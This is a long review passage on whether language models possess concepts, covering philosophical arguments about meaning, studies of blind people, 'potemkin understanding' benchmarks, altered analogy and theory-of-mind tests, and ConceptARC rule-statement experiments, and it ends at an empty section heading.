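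Hattiangadi and Schoubye object even to the claim that a model can learn "and" from text alone. An electrical circuit that turns on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure as "and", yet it is not thinking about anything. They say that a model can mean "and" only if the sentences it joins already mean something. This condition is reasonable, but it makes their argument about "and" depend entirely on their argument about all the other words.

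### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

The philosopher Hilary Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because some people in his community could tell the difference. Tyler Burge took this further. He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. It is natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis, so he had the concept even though he misunderstood it.

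Burge then imagined the same man in a community where people also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. His body and past experiences are the same, but what he tells the doctor is now true, and it is about a different condition. So which concept a person has depends partly on how other people use the word, a view called social externalism.

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that a chatbot could share human concepts without having a body. His example was a medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. To do this well, it would have to keep track of facts such as whether a patient has a rash, so part of the function of its internal states would be to carry information about rashes. It would also need to recombine what it represented, as Evans required of concepts, because a patient might report swelling in the ankle or in the abdomen.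 It would also defer to other speakers. If it called a drawing in marker pen a "tattoo" and a patient corrected it, it would change how it used the word, as the patient in Burge's thought experiment did.

Butlin did not think this was true of GPT-3, whose function was only to continue text. GPT-3 might correctly output the name of the king who came before John, but it could do so by representing which sentences are common, without representing any kings. People also used GPT-3 for other purposes, but Butlin thought those uses were irrelevant because they had not shaped the system.

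Today's chatbots may qualify by this standard. Millière and Buckner, following earlier work by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, describe how post-training might give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. If human raters reward accurate answers, training will favour states that help produce them. How far this happens depends on what the raters actually reward.

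Philosophers also disagree about what deferring to other speakers involves. Saul Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are not talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that language models cannot have this intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch replies that models are built to continue existing patterns of use, and that this serves the same purpose as the intention. Jessica Pepp goes further and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough.

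Pepp's condition seems too easy to meet if the question is about concepts, since a parrot that had picked up the word "Napoleon" might pass. Butlin's condition that the system must adjust when corrected is stricter, and researchers can test it. Even so, a woman who has heard the word "quark" only once can use it to ask about quarks, though she can do almost nothing else with the concept. Social externalism explains how a model's words could be about the right things, but leaves open how much the model understands about them.

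### What people born blind know

People who have been blind from birth learn about colour mostly from what others say, which makes them the nearest human comparison to an agent that learns from text alone. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl named Kelli. When they told her to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children of about three tilted their heads back. When they told her to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they said she could look, she explored it with her hands. She also understood that other people's looking was different from hers, and hid a toy when asked to stop her mother from seeing it.

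In one study, Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University asked 25 blind and 22 sighted adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Both groups distinguished a brief "peek" from a long "stare", and a strong "blaze" from a weaker "glow". The researchers found no difference between the two groups' judgments of the visual verbs.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults about the appearance of animals. Participants ranked the animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour. This would be surprising if blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. The disagreements suggested that blind participants had often inferred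 an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they tended to group bats with mammals by texture but with birds by shape.

Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that blind people might also pick up knowledge of animals' appearance from which words tend to occur together. They showed that similarities computed from text alone partly matched people's judgments of how animals look. Language models could learn from the same patterns.

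A later study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They gave similar reasons and made similar judgments about invented objects. The blind participants knew less about the colours of particular things, but they understood why some kinds of thing have a typical colour and others don't. This fits conceptual role theory well.

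The studies of blind people are weaker evidence about language models. Blind people can touch, hear and move around, so they know what it is to perceive something, and Kelli could connect "look" with exploring by hand. They also learn words from people who are attending to the same things. The studies show that someone can learn a great deal about colour without sight, but not that a system could do so without any senses.

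### Asking models about smell and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini). Some scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. Others covered how much people experience it through each sense, or through movements of each part of the body. For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model's ratings agreed with a person's less than two people's ratings agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement.

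| Scales | Comparisons | No evidence of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and movement. Unlike GPT-3.5, it was trained on images as well as text, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales that people's ratings link to vision. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect. GPT-4 also caught up with people on taste, where GPT-3.5 had been far behind, and images can hardly have taught it about taste. Gemini was trained on images too, but it fell short on every sense. So some of GPT-4's advantage probably came from other improvements.

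Work on older models has isolated the effect of image training more cleanly. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Sandro Pezzelle and colleagues found that image training brought models closer to people's judgments of concrete words but did little for abstract ones.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models, including recent ones that accept images, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales covering the senses, movement, emotion and social life. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89 between groups of people. This gap is smaller than the older results might suggest, but the scores don't measure how much images contributed to the models' performance.

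The models did much worse when they had to say what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into types, such as feelings, social situations and associated words, and compared how often each word drew each type of answer from models and from people. The highest correlation between models and people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more associated words and fewer feelings than people did. The people in that experiment answered in German, but another experiment with different words and types of answer gave a similar result.

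Neither feature ratings nor feature lists directly measure whether a model has a concept. Someone with no sense of smell might rate "flower" unusually low for smell and still have the concept of a flower. The ratings show what a model can report when asked about a particular feature, and the lists show which features it mentions on its own. A model could do poorly on the lists just because it has a different habit of answering.

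### Which concepts text could supply

The case for learning from text alone is strongest for logical and mathematical concepts. Someone who reasons correctly with "and" on unfamiliar subjects, or gets new sums right, meets most of Peacocke and Gallistel's requirements, and neither task requires seeing anything. Many social concepts, such as contract and debt, also consist largely of written rules. But people connect justice with feelings and situations as well as rules, so text may supply less of that concept than Piantadosi and Hill's argument suggests.

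It makes sense to say that a learner can have part of a perceptual concept such as red or coconut. Text can teach a model what coconuts are used for and which colours resemble each other, but the model needs more than text to recognise a coconut or a colour. It does not need a human body. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs, so their argument does not apply to a chatbot that was also trained on images.

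Other concepts may require experience. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Some philosophers conclude that there is a concept of red that only people who have seen red can possess. If they are right, no text could supply it. Derek Ball denies that such concepts exist. He argues from social externalism that Mary already shared everyone else's concept of red while she was in the room, because she used the word as part of their community. If there are two concepts of red, and only one requires seeing it, blind adults who can explain why stop signs share a colour have only the other.

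The two sides differ in how clearly they say what would prove them wrong. Bender and Koller wrote that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples, became as accurate at translation as systems trained on translations. But they then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding, so it is hard to know what result from a text-only model would change their minds. A better test would be to give such a model a few labelled objects and see whether it could identify others that it had encountered only in written descriptions. A second model, trained without those descriptions, would show how much could be learned from the labels alone.

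Piantadosi and Hill say their claim is empirical. It would be wrong if the relations between a model's internal states were unlike the relations between people's concepts. The low scores for abstract words count somewhat against the claim, since reference should matter least for those words. Butlin's case for chatbots would fail if chatbots ignored corrections or did not track the facts they were built to deal with. His case against pure language models is harder to test, because it depends on what training selected them to do and not just on what they can do now.

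Under Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of intention, a model would meet much of their description of what Sita has if it had separate internal states for the two sorts of bat and those states explained what it wrote. Researchers can look for such states and change them to see whether the model's answers change.

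## Models that define a concept but misapply it

Training text contains definitions of almost every named concept, so language models can usually define them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can also use the concepts they define.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The experimenters then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of its third line. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

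Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin" for cases in which a model correctly answers the questions that would prove understanding in a human, yet misapplies the concept in a way no human would. The name refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why exams work on people

An exam includes only a few of the questions one could ask about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can discover the mistake with one or two questions.

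To make this exact, they treat a reading of a concept as a function f that answers yes or no for every possible case. Let f* be the correct reading, and let H be the set of readings that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone set if it is a smallest set for which this holds:

for every f in H, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

If a person's interpretation of a concept gives the right answer to every question in S, that interpretation is correct. A potemkin arises when a model answers every question in S correctly but gets some other case wrong.

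Suppose people understand "uncle" in only three ways, leaving aside uncles by marriage. The table shows who would count as your uncle in each, along with one model's answers.

| Reading | A family friend you call "uncle" | Your mother's brother | Your father's brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's brother (correct) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any man you call "uncle" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A father's brother only | No | No | Yes |
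| The model | No | Yes | No |

Neither question is enough on its own. People who count only a father's brother as an uncle still get the question about the family friend right, and people who count family friends still get the question about your mother's brother right. Only people with the correct reading get both right, so the two questions together form a keystone set. The model gets both right and then denies that your father's brother is your uncle, which nobody in the table would do.

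An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model if it catches every misunderstanding the model might have. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that such exams are valid only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do, which is slightly too strong. A model that took "uncle" to mean any woman in the family would have a very strange misunderstanding, but asking whether your mother's brother is your uncle would expose it. It is hard to know whether an exam would catch every misunderstanding a model might have, because nobody has a list of them comparable to what teachers have learned from long experience about how people go wrong.

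### Defining and using

The benchmark covers 32 concepts. Twelve are literary techniques such as the haiku, nine come from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, and eleven are psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models took part: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks:

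- **Classify:** decide whether something is an example of the concept. The material included poems from recent competitions, games devised by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generate:** produce an example that meets extra conditions, such as a game in which every payoff is a different number.
- **Edit:** change something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku with some words missing.

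The potemkin rate is based on the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. On the classification task, a model that guessed would be right half the time, so the rate is twice the share of wrong answers, which gives guessing a rate of 1. The overall rate for classification was 0.55, meaning 27.5% of the answers were wrong. A model would get the same result if it knew the answers to 45% of the questions and guessed the rest. The rates for generating and editing, which were not doubled, were both 0.40.

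The next table gives the plain share of wrong answers. The figures for each subject are simple averages over the seven models.

| Subject | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The results suggest that some errors were not failures to understand the concept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating examples of biases or editing posts about them, but it misclassified 31% of the Reddit posts. It seems to have had at least some idea of what the biases were. The correct label for each post was the majority view of three psychologists, and a competent psychologist might sometimes disagree with it.

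In game theory, Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task. Some of these tasks asked for a game with three choices for each player and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. A person could fully understand Pareto optimality and still lose track of the numbers.

### Models that mark their own work

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no consistent idea at all. They asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one fitted the concept. For instance, a model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme, a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds, and then deny that the pair was one. The models contradicted themselves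 in about 11% of cases, giving an incoherence score of 0.22, which is twice that rate.

This result poses a problem for the formal definition of a potemkin, which assumes that a model interprets each concept in one way. A model that gives different answers about the same example on different occasions doesn't have a single function f to compare with the correct one.

A further test drew its concepts from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and professional subjects, rather than from a prepared list. The researchers gave a model an MMLU question. If the model answered correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. It also wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, so that it could not do well by marking every answer correct. The model then marked the answers. Its marks differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time,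 which gives a potemkin rate of 0.62.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe this rate as a lower bound. When a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the marking is wrong, and they count both cases as misunderstanding. When a model gives a wrong answer and then marks it correct, the error isn't counted, so the true rate could only be higher.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. The first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. The model answered that they were third cousins, which is correct because they share great-great-grandparents, but then marked that answer wrong.

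The argument for a lower bound works only if every mistake shows a misunderstanding. A student who finds a careless error when checking her exam has also disagreed with her own answer, but this doesn't show that she lacks the concept. Answering one multiple-choice question correctly is also a very weak keystone, since people can do that by luck.

The models that do worst also differ between the two self-marking tests. These are the shares, before doubling, of cases in which each of four models contradicted itself.

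| Model | Judging its own examples | Marking its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |

Claude ranked first among the models at marking its answers but second to last at judging its examples. If both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts, they would probably rank the models in roughly the same order. At least one of the tests must therefore depend heavily on something else, which is a problem of construct validity.

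### Would people do better?

People can also define concepts they cannot apply. A student can memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium without being able to use it, and a small child can recite number words without being able to hand over three toys. If this is common, a correct definition does not reliably show understanding even in people, and many of the models' errors may resemble human ones.

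Mancoridis and colleagues responded by making the keystone harder. A model now had to define a concept and classify up to four examples correctly. They estimated how often a model that passed would get ten more classification questions right. The figure rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with four examples, which they considered a modest improvement.

But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. A model that was right 91% of the time would meet it only about 40% of the time. The 19% is also higher than we would expect if errors were spread evenly over the concepts, since a model that was right 72% of the time would then get ten in a row right only about 4% of the time. The models had probably learned to apply some concepts reliably and others badly, as students often do.

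The researchers also gave examples of errors they thought no person who understood the concept would make. GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. It then failed to name a possible length for the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although any number between 5 and 9 would do. The example is convincing, but the researchers selected it, and they did not report how people score on the benchmark. They define a potemkin as an error that no human would make after answering the keystone correctly. Without human scores, the rates show how often models misapply concepts they can define, but not how many of those errors are potemkins. Giving the same tasks to a few dozen people who can define the concepts would largely settle that question.

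A correct definition would still be poor evidence that a model has the concept, whatever people's scores turned out to be. Suppose a model gives correct definitions in 94 of 100 cases, including all 50 in which it has the concept. It then also gives correct definitions in 44 of the 50 cases in which it lacks the concept. A correct definition is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely when the model has the concept as when it lacks it (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.88). If the model had the concept in 80 of the cases and defined it correctly in all of them, the ratio would be only about 1.4.

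Another complaint is that doubling the classification error rate makes the results sound worse than they are. Many readers would take a rate of 0.55 to mean that the models were wrong more than half the time, when they were wrong 28% of the time. Some adjustment is still reasonable when comparing a yes-or-no question with writing a haiku, because guessing answers the question correctly half the time but almost never produces a haiku. The error rates for generating and editing, at 40%, are high without any adjustment.

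A defender of the models could also say that these are failures of performance, and that GPT-4o knew "out" does not rhyme with "soft" but did not use this knowledge when it chose the word. If so, a model that works through a problem before answering should do better. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, compared with an average of 23% for the other six models, but it also tied for worst at editing.

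### Newer models

All the models in the benchmark date from before mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication on models released in 2026. We therefore can't assume that its rates describe current systems.

The closest evidence comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), which used 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the new definition, both GPT models used the word's usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition caused them to switch. These results show that the best current models can apply a definition they are given, but the study did not test whether they correctly apply concepts they have defined themselves.

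In another experiment, Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 questions about words as used at a fictional trading desk and restaurant group. Giving it the true definitions corrected 209 wrong answers and spoiled 6 right ones. When the model wrote its own definitions without seeing the true ones, the definitions corrected 86 answers and spoiled 79. The model could not have known the local meanings, so these mistakes don't show a lack of understanding. But its own definitions seem to have affected its answers, which is some evidence that defining a word and using it are connected.

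Other recent papers report similar gaps. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) finds that models have extensive knowledge of technical terms and can detect when one is used in the wrong context, but sometimes reject correct definitions and miss omissions in faulty ones. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) finds that models can often describe a newly coined Chinese expression but not recover the form it came from. This gap is less like a potemkin, because many people use "OK" correctly without knowing its origin.

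*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related failure called the reversal curse, in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A. For example, a model may correctly name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. The survey concludes that models' understanding in use is "real but uneven".

### How much a definition can carry

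Treating a correct definition as proof of understanding assumes that a definition contains most of what one needs to apply the concept. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how much of a concept one model can pass to another in words. They tested 1,270 concepts that people use to judge texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The 14 main models were open ones of various sizes, and each test had three steps:

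1. A sender model read a description of the concept and labelled a set of texts yes or no.
2. A receiver model saw the texts and labels, but not the description, and wrote its own description of the concept.
3. The sender labelled new texts using the receiver's description, and the researchers compared the result with the labels it gave using the original one.

If the two sets of labels matched, the receiver had put the sender's concept into words. For comparison, the researchers included simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They also looked at how the results changed as the models became more capable.

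| Result | Number of concepts | Typical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on about as well as the simple rules | 321 | Patterns in one part of a text, such as a setup and punchline |
| Still improving with more capable models | 884 | Structure of a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levelled off below the simple rules | 65 | Social identity, such as a community's in-jokes |

The 884 concepts may or may not eventually be conveyed, since the forecast is a projection from the models tested. The 65 look harder to convey. GPT-5.6 is far more capable than the other models but still fell short on all of them, and giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 made no difference.

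The best form of description depended on the model. No form worked for models of up to 3 billion parameters, which could not apply even the simple rules. At 7 billion, an explanation of how the concept works was best for 47% of concepts. At 70 billion, a combination of name, definition, explanation and examples was best for 66%. Adding four examples to a definition hardly helped. In a trial with 449 concepts, each of two larger models improved noticeably on about 40, but only four of these were the same for both, the number expected by chance.

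People often agree about the concepts that models could not convey. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or highly on 28 of those. For example, trained annotators largely agreed about whom a dark joke was aimed at, presumably relying on knowledge of the groups involved that a description of the concept leaves out.

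The study measures whether the receiver recovers the sender's rule, not whether the rule is correct. A sender that took satire to mean any joke about a politician could pass on that mistake perfectly. So the 321 successes are not a count of concepts the models have, and a model could do well on this test while misapplying a concept it had correctly defined.

The results suggest that a correct definition is better evidence of understanding for some concepts than for others. The definition of a haiku in the potemkin benchmark is almost all you need to recognise one, provided you can count syllables. Catastrophizing is defined as assuming that the worst will happen, but to apply that definition you must also judge whether someone's fears are reasonable in their situation. A model that defines catastrophizing correctly and then misjudges a Reddit post may lack the knowledge of people's lives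 needed for that judgment. A model that defines a haiku and then writes one with the wrong number of syllables has failed to follow its own definition.

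## What altered tests and stated rules reveal

A right answer may come from a concept or from a shortcut. To find out which, experimenters can change a detail of the test that shouldn't matter to anyone who has the concept, and see whether the agent still succeeds.

Psychologists have altered a test of this kind for infants. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, as if they preferred helpers. But the circle had also bounced when it got to the top. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues varied the bouncing, and infants tended to choose the shape from the scene where the circle bounced, even if that shape had pushed it down. When the circle bounced in both scenes, they chose each shape about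 half the time. Hamlin replied that small differences in Scarf's version might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024 researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

Melanie Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* because she thinks AI researchers rarely test one another's explanations so persistently. She recommends six principles:

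- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines.
- Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run controls for the alternatives.
- Vary the test items to see whether success holds up.
- Ask what mechanism produced the answers.
- Distinguish competence from performance.
- Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

An altered test is fair only if people who have the concept can still pass it, so experimenters need to give the new version to people too. The alteration also has to make the shortcut fail, and in the experiments on pigeons, new pictures often did not do this.

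### Letter strings in a new alphabet

In a typical letter-string analogy, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the test taker must say what i j k l should change to. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average college student on most types of these problems. But training text is full of the alphabet in its usual order, so a model might answer correctly by reproducing that order. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 similar problems with a reordered alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this test to more alphabets and later models.

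One of their alphabets is the usual one with b and u swapped, so it begins with a, u, c and d. Suppose that a u c d changes to a u c e, and the solver has to change q r s t in the same way. The last letter moves forward one place, and in this alphabet b comes after t, so the answer is q r s b. A solver that reverted to the usual alphabet would answer q r s u.

On the simplest problems, people were right 75% of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the usual one, while the models did much worse with the new ones, especially when symbols replaced the letters. Harder problems added changes such as a reversed string or doubled letters. People scored only between 26% and 36% on these, so a model's failure on them is weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy.

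Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle called a digit matrix, a three-by-three grid of numbers with a pattern and one blank to fill in.

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank at the bottom right | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Blank in a random position | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |

In Lewis and Mitchell's tests, the models did better than people on digit puzzles when the blank was at the end, but not when it was moved elsewhere. A blank at the end lets a model continue the text, which is what its training rewarded. GPT-4 could identify the blank's position in all nine places, so it had not misunderstood the layout. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so the models had not just memorised sequences of digits. If Lewis and Mitchell had tried only that change, they would have concluded that the models were as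 robust as people.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new alphabets also test counting, which language models do badly, because the solver has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to find the positions without being told to, and did about as well as people.

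This is a good defence, since someone can understand an analogy and still lose their place in a list. But the comparison changed two things at once, because the model with code could also write out its reasoning, while Webb and colleagues told the model without code to give only its answer. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. The models may therefore have been able to do each step but not to combine the steps without writing out their reasoning. Either explanation makes the failures weaker evidence against analogical reasoning than they first seemed.

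All these models date from early 2024 or before, so their scores are old. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one kind of analogy, though GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. Language models still have difficulty with analogies. *ARCANA* (2026) reports that people reliably solve its puzzles, which require analogies between seemingly unrelated things, and that a range of language models do worse.

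### What Sam thinks is in the bag

Psychologists often test for the concept of a false belief with the unexpected-contents task. A child opens a tube of sweets and finds pencils in it. The experimenter closes the tube and asks what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. Most three-year-olds say pencils, but by age five most children say sweets.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, turned the task into stories for language models. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The model then has to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. In early 2023 Kosinski reported that a late version of GPT-3 had solved 93% of his tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children solve.

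Tomer Ullman at Harvard University responded with small changes to the stories. He made the bag out of transparent plastic, so Sam could see the popcorn, and the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate. It made the same mistake when a trusted friend had told Sam what was inside. Anyone who understands why Sam is wrong in the original story will also understand why she is right in these. The model seems to have learned that in such stories the character believes the label.

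Kosinski's final paper, published in 2024, gave a model credit for a task only if it answered correctly in eight versions of the story, including some in which the character's belief was true. The model that had scored 93% now solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds. The tasks were also new, so the stricter scoring may not account for the whole drop. But a model that always answered according to the label would have passed the original story and failed the versions with true beliefs.

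In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on several tests of reasoning about other minds. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs but badly on stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. When asked whether the speaker knew the fact, GPT-4 tended to say that the story didn't make this clear. When the experimenters asked instead whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it got every story right, which revealed an ability the original question had hidden. A Llama model had seemed better than people at the original test, but changing the test revealed that it was using a shortcut, saying that speakers didn't know even when they did.

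Ullman's transparent-bag test is much less useful now because it has been public since 2023, and any recent model may have been trained on it and on the explanation of the right answer. Researchers can write new variants, but Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued in 2025 that more tests of this sort had not brought people closer to agreement. Researchers can agree on every score and still disagree about whether a model has the concept, because some expect a model with the concept to give the answers people give, and others expect it to reach those answers by the same kind of computation.

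Another criticism is that these tests measure whether a model can correctly predict what someone believes, not whether it can use that prediction. In late 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues gave models stories, such as one in which Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps and walks to the till. GPT-4o almost always answered that Mary did not know about the mould. When asked whether she would pay for the crisps or complain, it was right only about half the time. Matthew Riemer and colleagues made the criticism more general in 2025. A player who knows that her opponent always plays rock should play paper, but the models they tested were often much better at predicting a partner's moves than at choosing their own moves accordingly.

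This is a serious gap if having the concept of belief means being able to reason with it. It resembles the gap between defining a concept and applying it, and may have some of the same explanations. GPT-4o might have the information that Mary has no reason to complain but not use it when answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, did much better on questions about what Mary would do.

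### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC mixes many concepts and may have been too hard to be informative at the time. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore introduced simpler tasks that each focus on one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different.

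In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 480 ConceptARC problems and asked each for the finished grid and the rule. The models received the grids as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit them.

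In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. A person stated roughly that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digits that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. Nobody had intended the digits to mean anything beyond colour. The proposed rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another task, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row, with colours written as digits. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the digits that occurred least often and returning the second smallest of them. For the row 1 5 8, where each digit occurs once, this rule correctly returns 5. For the row 8 1 5, it would still return 5, but the middle colour is 1.

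| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, when the grid was correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% |
| People | 73% | 91% |

o3 did slightly better than people by the usual measure. But it gave an unintended or wrong rule for more than a quarter of the grids it got right, which suggests that its score overstates its grasp of the concepts.

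The figure for people is uncertain because it leaves out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had the wrong idea in all of those cases, their figure would be 74%, about the same as the models'. That is unlikely, since people who write carelessly may still have understood the task, but the true difference could be much smaller than the table shows. People also saw the grids as pictures, so they had no digits to sort. People working from rows of digits might find some of the same shortcuts.

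A stated rule may also not describe how the model found its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the accompanying rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the model solved the task, though a model could still solve it one way and then write down a different rule that gives the same grid. The rules also varied when the researchers ran 48 of the problems three times, with each model's rule falling into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

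Asking models to state the rule can also reveal competence. Given pictures instead of digits, o3 produced the right grid 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which has little to do with understanding "above" or "inside".

The same team later found that the choice of digits still affected a newer model's performance. They replaced each digit in the public ARC problems with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the original version of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The rules were the same, so GPT-5.2 must have relied partly on its familiarity with the digits.

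### Five uses of one rule

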